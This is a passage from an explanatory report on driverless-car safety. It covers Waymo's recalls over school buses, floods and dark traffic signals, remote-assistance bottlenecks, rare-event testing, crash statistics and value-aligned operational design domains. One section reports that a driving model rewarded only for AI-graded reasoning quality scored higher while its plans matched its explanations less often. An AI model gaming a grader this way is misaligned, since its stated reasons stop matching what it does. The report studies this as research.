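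Waymo had also designed the cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is useful when, for example, a city bus needs room to pull out. But while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as obstructing the bus and make it drive on to clear the path.

The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend, and the cars then sometimes wrongly concluded that they were blocking a school bus. This error triggered the violations, but it was dangerous because the cars put making room for the bus ahead of waiting. Even if a bus did need more room, hardly anyone would want a car to make room by driving past children getting off. Before August, a test with a school bus would probably have shown the car waiting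 correctly and so would not have revealed the wrong priority.

Waymo's remedy was a software update that no longer ranks moving out of the way above "appropriately remaining stationary" for a school bus with its signals on. This change is much clearer evidence of a wrong priority than the "and/or" in the company's later filing about freeway construction zones.

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down the other side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the federal investigation that the incident prompted in October. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

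### Violations before and after the fix

Cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars from the start of the school year to 20 November 2025, about 1.5 a week, according to *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour covered by its recall, so the rule about obstructing buses may not explain every violation.

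Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November. The district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote to reassure it on 5 November, although some of those cars may not have had the update yet. More violations followed, and the district had counted 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. It had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

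Judging by those figures, the update seems to have helped in Austin. Six violations in about 15 weeks is 0.4 a week, roughly a quarter of the earlier rate. However, the later period included the winter holidays, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met in either period.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency said most of the incidents it had identified nationally happened after Waymo finished the update. In Austin most happened before the update, so NHTSA must have counted incidents in other places, or incidents that led to no ticket. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*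 (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying that its cars have received no citations since March.

At least one later violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. On 12 January, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Even a perfect correction to the order of priorities would not have prevented this. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month and has not yet determined a probable cause.

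The school district had proposed a remedy that didn't depend on the cause. In its November letter, it demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have narrowed the ODD by time of day, much as Waymo later narrowed it by road type when it left the freeways. Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused. The restriction would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours, and the company said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

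### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

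Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, because a slower car is less likely to lose its grip and a sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash. In a flood, most of the danger comes from the depth and the current, and a car that enters slowly is still exposed to both. People would want the car to stop before reaching the water, or turn back, unless it had good evidence that the road was passable.

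NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting floodwater. Waymo left the cause field blank. Its designers may have overweighted the danger of stopping in fast traffic, or the software may have continued by default because it could not estimate the water's depth. In either case the car had detected the hazard, so the failure was at least partly in how the designers had decided it should respond. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, the earliest produced in March 2022.

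Waymo changed its ODD on the day of the accident, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. According to the filing, this interim remedy changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude "additional operating conditions" with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

The word "additional" implies that the earlier limits had let the car drive to that road, on a day when FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported two flash flood warnings in the area. A limit on driving in rain would have been a poor substitute for a limit on driving through water. The invented motorway ODD in the first section allows a car to drive in dry weather or light rain. An hour after a storm, the rain may have stopped while an underpass is still flooded, and the car would satisfy every row of the table.

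The interim remedy has a similar gap. It excludes only the places and times where floods are likely, so it would not help if a water main burst on a sunny day. To handle that, the car needs a rule for what to do when it detects water, which the final remedy presumably has to supply.

### Stopping at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed the replies.

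The cars managed well at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told the city's supervisors that by evening the cars were meeting so many dark junctions that the requests overloaded the system. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Video at the same hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind stationary robotaxis. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

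People wanted the cars to cross junctions carefully, keep moving where possible and, above all, stay out of the way of fire engines. A short wait for confirmation serves those aims well when only one car is waiting at one junction. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller power cuts. But the harm done by a waiting car depends on how long it waits and how many others are waiting nearby, and the cars requested confirmation without accounting for either.

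Writing "working traffic signals" into the ODD would not have helped. The cars were already in traffic when the power failed, so every car near a dark junction would have left its ODD at once and started looking for somewhere to stop. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

### Remote assistance when many cars need it

Remote assistance is advice or information that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. The car's own system keeps driving while the person answers a question, such as whether a bus has its signals on. Remote assistance lets a company deploy cars without specifying the right response to every event, because a person can supply the missing judgement.

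The weakness of this arrangement is that the human can be wrong. The worker in Michigan, viewing an Austin street remotely, gave an answer that anyone standing there would have known was false. The car had already stopped, so the check made its behaviour worse.

A less obvious weakness appears when many cars need help at once. On an ordinary day, a small staff can cover a large fleet because requests come from unrelated causes, such as a badly parked van or a fallen branch, but a power cut gives the whole fleet the same reason to ask for help.

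The effect is easy to calculate for an invented fleet. Let N be the number of cars, Z the time a car drives between requests, and R the time it stands still for each one. The fleet then sends N / (Z + R) requests per hour. If the assistants are busy all the time and can answer X requests per hour, the two rates must be equal, so

R = N / X − Z

Suppose there are 500 cars and 10 assistants, and each answer takes one minute.

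| | Ordinary day | Power cut | Power cut, double staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 5 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Answers possible per hour | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Time stopped per request | About 1 minute | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cars stopped at any moment | About 2 | 350 | 200 |

On the ordinary day, two assistants would almost be enough, and ten seem more than enough. During the power cut, keeping up with requests would take at least 32. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that stopped robotaxis blocked others, so a company may have to free particular cars first instead of treating each one separately. The formula leaves out this blocking, which made the San Francisco episode worse. Smith also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests added to the delay. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational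 management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

Other fallbacks weaken at the same time. Smith notes that the cars could have received no help at all if the power cut had also brought down every wireless network. Emergency crews can move a stalled car by hand, as an Austin police officer did within two minutes in March 2026 when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, but in a city-wide emergency those crews have other work. One San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo and city officials later agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars, according to a hearing summary from the SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

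Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a live lane should count as Level 4, since a Level 4 system is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without help. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for that condition. He argues that Level 3 might be a more accurate label if the car simply pauses where no human driver would.

Waymo's fix was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised better emergency procedures. Fewer requests for human checks should mean shorter queues, but the software will sometimes cross on a judgement that a person would previously have checked. That is probably the right trade-off during a power cut. The update is also specific to a kind of event that has already happened. An earthquake might leave the signals working but fill the streets with rubble, and each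 car might then need a person to check something different. Developers can look for such events in advance, but somebody still has to decide how much waiting is acceptable when the whole fleet needs checks at once.

### People also pass school buses

Waymo has said that its safety record around school buses is better than that of human drivers, and people do often pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* reports that bus drivers across most US states counted 56,024 illegal passes on one day in the 2025–26 school year, which a national association of school transport officials extrapolated to 38.4 million a year. When the Waymo car passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, five non-Waymo vehicles did the same.

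In Austin, cameras caught about 8,000 drivers between mid-August and 10 February, compared with 25 violations by Waymo. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* divides these figures by about 2.1 million vehicles in the Austin area and just over 100 Waymo cars, and concludes that a Waymo car was 65 times as likely to commit a violation. That overstates the difference, because a robotaxi is on the road for far more of the day than a private car, and many of the 2.1 million vehicles may never meet one of the district's buses. If each Waymo car met ten times as many stopped buses as the average vehicle, its rate per stopped bus would still be 6.5 times as high, but if it met a hundred times as many, its rate would be lower than that of human drivers. A reliable comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group met, including those they stopped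 for.

Only 1% of ticketed drivers in Austin offend again, while Waymo kept getting tickets. "The Waymos were not learning," the assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune. Comparing a fleet with one person is a little unfair, but the cars share software, so a ticket doesn't change how they drive until engineers update the program. An update can then reach every car within a fortnight.

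Even a favourable rate would not show that the software had the right priorities. In a federal study cited by School Transportation News, over 30% of people who passed school buses did not care and another 25% were in a hurry. Parents would not accept those priorities in a machine just because they are common among drivers. Waymo seems to have partly accepted this, since its Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses and still decided to recall the software.

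For floods there is even less to compare. People drive into floodwater too, but Waymo did not report in its filing how many flooded roads its cars have met and avoided. At dark signals, the human record matters less than the fact that the cars' failures are connected. Cars at several junctions can be held up waiting for the same person to answer a question, while a nervous driver who hesitates at a dead traffic light holds up only one junction.

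## Training and testing on rare events

A school bus, a flood and a power cut each exposed a failure in conditions that Waymo's ODD allowed. Developers want to find such failures before the public does. For cars, the standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2022), covers this work. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, for instance because the designers did not foresee a situation. It divides situations into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

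| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead brakes gently, and the system slows in time | Floodwater on a fast road, once a Waymo car had driven into it |
| Unknown | A kite lands on the road, and the system happens to steer around it | Waiting for a school bus, after Waymo's update of August 2025 and before anyone noticed its effect |

Developers can reduce the number of known hazardous situations by changing the system's design or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to operate. Unknown ones are harder to deal with because nobody can list them. Developers have to search for them and address the ones they find until the remaining risk is acceptable.

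The school bus case shows that a software change can move a situation from one area to another. Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, so a search for strange objects would not have found this problem.

### How Waymo selected rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of unusual events from Waymo's driving logs. Researchers use them to train and test end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. The test recordings include cities that do not appear in the training recordings.

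To find rare events, Waymo applied rules to labels that its software had added to the logs, such as the positions and predicted movements of other road users. It also used a language model that can interpret images to search for unusual objects. In one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those miles as too ordinary, which left roughly 0.03% of the original distance.

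At that frequency, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. These events are rare enough to have little effect on ordinary training but far more common than fatal crashes, which happen roughly once every 100 million miles in the United States.

The search criteria include road closures, flooded roads and uniformed people directing traffic, all of which later featured in Waymo recalls. They do not include school buses. Searching by criteria finds rare examples of things that somebody thought to look for, so it is better at adding examples of known kinds of event than at discovering new kinds.

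### Scoring more than one acceptable path

A common way to score a driving model is to measure the average distance between its planned path and the path the recorded car took. This works poorly when there are several good responses. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s and a mattress is 36 m ahead. The recorded driver steered 3 m to the left and passed it. A model that plans to stop after 30 m would avoid the mattress but be 30 m behind the recorded car after five seconds. A model that steers only 1.5 m to the left would clip the mattress but get a better score, because it would never be more than 1.5 m from the recorded car.

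Xu and colleagues had people rate alternative paths instead. A rater finds the earliest moment when the event is visible and the car has begun to respond. Another model generates up to 64 paths from that moment, and software narrows them to about a dozen varied ones. The rater then chooses three, at least one of which must be a good response. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

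The Rater Feedback Score then compares a model's plan with each rated path after three and five seconds:

score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here s is the rating and e is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. This ratio is calculated separately for sideways and lengthwise distance, and e is the larger of the two. At 11 m/s or more, the model may be up to 1 m to the side and 4 m ahead or behind after three seconds, and up to 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. At each of these two times, the model is scored against all three paths and keeps its best score. The final score is the average of the two best scores, with a minimum of 4.

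Suppose raters give 10 points for passing the mattress, 9 for stopping and 4 for driving straight into it.

| Planned path | Distance from recorded path after 5 s | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steers 3 m left | 0 m | 10 |
| Stops before the mattress | About 30 m | 9 |
| Steers 1.5 m left and clips it | 1.5 m | 6.6 |

The new score puts the paths in the right order, but the third path still gets 6.6 because 1.5 m is within the distance allowed after five seconds. This is above the rating of 6 that Xu and colleagues regard as enough for a safe and feasible path. A plan far from all three rated paths gets the minimum of 4, whether it is reckless or a sensible response that nobody rated.

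The deductions also involve a choice of values. The deduction for one safety fault equals the combined deductions for unnecessary braking and inefficient driving. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, as one that ends in a collision usually would, but the basic scale makes the kind of trade-off that Knox and colleagues criticised in reward functions.

Among 19 models submitted for testing, the two scores agreed only loosely. WayNet had one of the smallest distances from the recorded paths but a much lower rater score than most. Poutine, which trained with the rater score as its reward, reached a rater score of 7.99, while AutoVLA, which trained with distance as its reward, reached 7.56. The two models also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. All of these tests are open-loop, meaning that the car never carries out its plan, so they don't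 show where its small errors would lead.

### Generated scenes

Waymo can also simulate events that its cars have never recorded. Its simulator, the Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. The simulator can go beyond Waymo's own recordings because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, including footage of things no Waymo car has encountered. The simulator generates both camera images and readings for lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

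Engineers can describe a scene in words, or set the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. They can also replay a real event with the Waymo car acting differently, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

Two months later, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater, slowed down and drove in. The water was flowing across a 40 mph road, while the demonstration had shown standing water in a quiet cul-de-sac. A closer simulation would have helped only if someone had first decided that slowing down was the wrong response. Waymo published no figures on how much the generated scenes improve its cars' driving, and did not explain who decides what the car should do in them.

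Part of that decision is easy to automate, since a simulator can register a collision with an elephant, but other judgements are harder. Waymo suggests replaying an event to find out whether its car could safely have driven "more confidently" instead of yielding. The replay can show whether the cars would have touched, but not whether the other driver would have minded. People want more than to avoid contact, as when Cruise's robotaxi accelerated towards a pedestrian. A human driver's response in a recorded scene is at least some evidence of what people want, but a generated scene has no such evidence.

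### Models that explain their driving

Another approach is to train a model to state its reasons, in the hope that it will learn why a driver slowed down and not just when. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short explanation, for example that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans a path based on that explanation.

The model learned from 700,000 video segments, each labeled with an explanation of the driver's decision. Human annotators first listed what was visible in the two seconds before the decision. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, discarded segments with illegal or unsafe driving, and explained the decision using only what had been visible beforehand. People supplied or checked only about a tenth of the labels, and large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the rest by a similar procedure. Both kinds of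 label explain what the recorded driver did, so the driver's behavior is still the main standard for the right action.

NVIDIA tested the model in 75 difficult simulated scenes against a version that planned without explanations.

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
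| Distance between events of either kind | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, without close encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The car left the road less often, which is a real improvement. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but in 75 scenes a fall from 4% to 3% is a difference of about one scene, well within the margin of error. The last row hardly changed. On difficult recorded drives, planning accuracy improved by 12%, but NVIDIA measured this as the distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predictions.

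A further experiment shows that rewarding only good explanations can make a model less likely to follow them. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of cases in which the planned path matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%, and the paths moved slightly further from the recorded ones. Adding a reward for consistency raised the share that matched to 85%. The rate of close encounters fell substantially, from 6.2% to 3.7%, only when NVIDIA also added a reward for safety.

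NVIDIA has since developed smaller and larger versions. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes one that is small enough to run in a car and writes explanations only when needed. Training in a simulator improved this version's simulated driving by 48.9%. AlpaJudge, a separate model calibrated against human judgements, grades its explanations, selects training examples and supplies rewards. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported in August 2026 that a larger version, Alpamayo 2 Super, can also produce training labels.

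AI models can therefore label the right action, grade the reasoning and reward the result. This lets developers cover far more rare events than people could label. In *Alpamayo-R1*, GPT-5's checks of the labels agreed with human checks 92% of the time. But this average does not show whether the disagreements are concentrated in the strangest scenes, where developers most need the labels. If the labelling and grading models make the same mistake about, say, when to wait for a school bus, training will reinforce it until a person notices.

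### What miles without a failure can prove

However a developer trains its cars, it eventually has to show how often they fail. Suppose failures of some kind happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to test its cars for 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Showing that their rate is at most half the human rate would take 600 million miles without a fatal crash.

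By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. Some have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo car and other vehicles waiting at a traffic light, killing a person in one of the other vehicles. With no fatal crashes over that mileage, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. One fatal crash raises the bound to about 1.7 and two raise it to about 2.3, whoever was at fault. Waymo's mileage is therefore still too small to settle how its fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers.

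The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and expanding to new places. Miles driven before the August 2025 update, for example, were no evidence of how the cars would treat school buses after it. Waymo's total had passed 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Quartz (2026), so it was adding about 4 million a week. At that pace, a single version of the software would need about 75 weeks to cover 300 million miles.

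### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which are 32% of injury crashes by a federal estimate. That correction is uncertain and may vary between cities, but without it the human benchmark would be about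 2.6 and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently examined about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. The cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, according to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*.

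Differences of this size over this distance are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause less injury on city streets than the human driving they replace, but the comparisons have limits. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparisons don't cover them. Quartz reports that analysts have also pointed to the cars' reliance on roads Waymo has mapped in advance. And because the benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, it sets a lower standard than the "competent and careful" driver of UN Regulation No. 157.

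### A good average with a repeated failure

The same cars kept passing school buses. There is no contradiction here, because an overall crash rate adds up many kinds of event, and each counts only as much as it contributes to crashes:

overall rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ

Here f is how often a kind of event occurs per mile, and p is the chance that it leads to an injury crash. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles, passes it illegally every time, and injures somebody in one of every 1,000 passes. That would add one injury crash per 100 million miles, or 0.01 per million, and raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.68. The overall rate would still look excellent, even though over 271.3 million miles the cars would break the law about 2,700 times and injure about three people.

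The violations in Austin had even less effect on the total, because an illegal pass that hits nobody doesn't count as a crash. Averages can also hide smaller differences. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. Many of these rear-end crashes are probably other drivers hitting Waymo's cars, given the IIHS result.

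A company could reasonably reply that reducing total injuries matters most, and that more people might be hurt if a city banned its cars over their handling of school buses. This is a strong argument for keeping the service running, but not for tolerating a failure that engineers can identify and correct. Parents whose children ride the bus also bear the risk of this failure, while other people may get most of the benefit.

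### The heavy tail

Correcting failures one at a time works well only if there are not too many kinds of failure. Koopman has argued since *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that there may be too many. A distribution has a heavy tail when it includes so many kinds of very rare event that together they happen often.

In each of two hypothetical cities, a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first city has 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles of testing, developers in each city have seen about 100 surprises and fixed every kind they saw.

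| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Times a given kind has appeared | About 10 | Almost always 0 |
| Kinds fixed | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
| Dangerous surprises remaining | Almost none | 99.9% |

In the second city, another 100 million miles would bring another 100 surprises, nearly all of them new, so more testing of the same sort would hardly help.

Developers can get some idea of which city they are in by checking how often surprises repeat. According to a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past surprises whose kind has occurred only once. Waymo's publicly known failures at closed freeway lanes and school buses have repeated often, which is more like the first city. But regulators are more likely to notice failures that repeat, so the public record is biased toward them.

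The argument is weaker if one correction covers many kinds of surprise. A car that stops whenever it cannot tell what is ahead needs no separate rules for an elephant and a fallen wardrobe, and developers of models like Alpamayo hope that reasoning will also carry over to unfamiliar situations. But a general rule can fail in many situations at once, as when Waymo's cars all waited for confirmation at dark traffic signals.

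### An ODD with probabilities

An ordinary ODD lists the conditions a system may meet but not how often it will meet them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes adding these frequencies, using automatic trains as the main example. The method divides the ODD into classes of situation and gives each class a probability. Engineers specify how common each condition is and how conditions depend on each other, such as fewer pedestrians being out in the rain, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

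A system's measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. If a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, a test on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives 94% accuracy, while a test on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the right figure is 90.7%. A developer could likewise raise a driving system's score by testing mostly on sunny days.

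The proposal also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose the system may miss at most one person in a million, and its true miss rate is half that. To keep the chance of each kind of wrong verdict to at most 5%, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 32 million tests. The 3/n rule requires only 3 million, but the system must pass all of them, which it would do only about 22% of the time. Wiesbrock acknowledges that labelling so many tests is very time-consuming and recommends generating them in simulation, which again raises the problem of who labels the right action.

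Representative testing can also make the problem of averages worse. If one situation in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, a representative set of a million tests contains about 100 such situations. A system that fails all 100 and passes everything else scores 99.99%. Wiesbrock illustrates this danger with a train that fails to detect people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet roughly meets its target on average. The remedy is to apply the target to each group separately, using tests representative of that group.

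The same remedy would work for school buses if someone had made them a separate class. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within one, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. Each additional class needs its own large set of tests, and a situation that nobody has listed is not tested. Even with a complete set of probabilities, engineers would know only how often a car will meet a stopped school bus, and someone would still have to decide how long the car should wait.

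## An operational design domain that includes value priorities

An ordinary operational design domain (ODD) does not state how long a car should wait for a school bus or how much delay it should accept to avoid frightening someone. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding such priorities to the ODD. The resulting value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) states which goals a car may trade against each other without asking anyone, and under what conditions.

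Rakow and Schwammberger proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Brake or Drive* (2023). They pointed out that traffic rules leave many choices open, such as how far below the speed limit to drive to save fuel. Rules can also clash with other duties, as when a driver mounts the pavement to let an ambulance pass. They wanted designers to identify "moral operational domains", which would define the moral decisions a car may or must make in each situation. The car would grade its options roughly from good to bad and estimate its confidence in each grade. If its confidence was too low, it would return the decision to a person. They left the method for making such decisions to future work.

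### When no strategy is clearly best

The VODD builds on the model of conflict in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019). The model describes each road user, or agent, by its goals, beliefs and available actions. Beliefs can be wrong or contradictory, so an agent may have to consider several situations possible at once. A winning strategy is one that achieves the agent's goals in all of them. As Rakow and colleagues use the model, an agent faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, no strategy is clearly better than the others at achieving its goals.

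In an example from Damm and colleagues, car A has an obstacle ahead and aims to change lanes, while car B approaches from behind in the other lane. Under A's goals, pulling out after B is acceptable if B is fast, but going first is preferable if B is slow. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar indicates that B is slow.

| A's strategy | If B is fast | If B is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until B has passed | Achieves A's goals | Does not |
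| Pull out ahead of B | Does not | Achieves A's goals |

Neither strategy works in both cases, but B can end the conflict by telling A its speed. If that is not enough, the cars can share their plans, then their goals. As a last resort, they negotiate which goals to give up, using a numerical value for each combination of goals. Damm and colleagues note that these numbers would have to reflect ethics and law, so somebody still has to make the value judgement.

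Rakow and colleagues extend the model to conflicts between a car's own task and its social obligations. They represent the obligations as a second, imaginary agent with its own goals. Unlike another driver, this agent cannot get in the car's way, so the car can always ignore it.

### Three ways to stop frightening a cyclist

Suppose a prototype car has two goals: to keep travel time short and to avoid making cyclists uncomfortable. It overtakes a cyclist legally but so closely that the cyclist feels intimidated. The two goals are in conflict, but the car has no evidence of this because it cannot detect discomfort.

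Rakow and colleagues write that adjusting any one part of the model can remove the conflict. Designers could change the car's beliefs by enabling it to recognise signs of discomfort, its actions by disabling close overtakes of cyclists, or its goals by relaxing the travel-time target and giving more priority to overtaking distance.

If an autonomous car gives travel time too much weight, it will pass cyclists just as closely after it has learned to recognise their discomfort. Disabling close overtakes works without a discomfort sensor, but a rule written for cyclists would not protect a horse rider when the maker widens the operational design domain to country lanes. A goal of leaving people outside the car enough room could cover both cyclists and horse riders.

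Designers also have to find out what bothers cyclists. Rakow and colleagues suggest starting with cautious assumptions about people's values, searching a simplified model for situations where the car's behaviour conflicts with those values, and showing the situations to the people concerned. Cyclists might then mention splashing or noise as well as distance. Complaints after deployment can reveal more, but designers won't be able to explain a complaint about being splashed from a log that contains only distance and speed.

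### The two parts of a VODD

A VODD's scope of autonomy is a hierarchy of goals that the car may sacrifice by itself, according to their importance. The hierarchy can be partial, with some goals unranked relative to each other. The domain consists of entry conditions, invariants that must hold throughout, and exit conditions. Each condition has a required level of confidence, and the exit conditions also specify who takes over.

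In Rakow and colleagues' example, a car on a highway may trade off lower emissions, shorter travel time and smoother traffic. The three goals are unranked.

| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Entry | The car does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds |
| Invariant | It does not plan to leave within 30 seconds |
| Invariant | It is on the highway in normal traffic |
| Invariant | Its mission is to reach location Z |
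| Exit | It is 85% confident that travel time will increase by more than the 20% the driver allows, so it asks the driver for input |
| Exit | It is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, so it transfers control |

The difference between 60 and 30 seconds prevents the car from taking over and then handing back almost at once.

For example, suppose the exit for Z is 130 km away, or 60 minutes at 130 km/h. The driver's 20% tolerance allows 72 minutes. The car meets the entry condition and takes over. To reduce emissions, it covers the first 65 km at 110 km/h, which takes 35.5 minutes instead of 30. It needs no permission, because emissions and travel time are unranked.

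It then receives a report of 20 km of slow traffic ahead, where it will average either 80 or 60 km/h. It plans to drive the last 45 km at 130 km/h.

| Speed over the first 65 km | Total time if slow traffic moves at 80 km/h | Total time if it moves at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 110 km/h | 71.2 minutes | 76.2 minutes |
| 130 km/h | 65.8 minutes | 70.8 minutes |

At first the car estimates a 60% chance of the lower speed, so it continues without asking. When further reports raise the estimate to 85%, it asks the driver, who agrees to arrive late. If the car had driven at 130 km/h from the start, it would have stayed within the limit in either case. It used up the time it later needed by choosing to save fuel, although the VODD permitted that choice.

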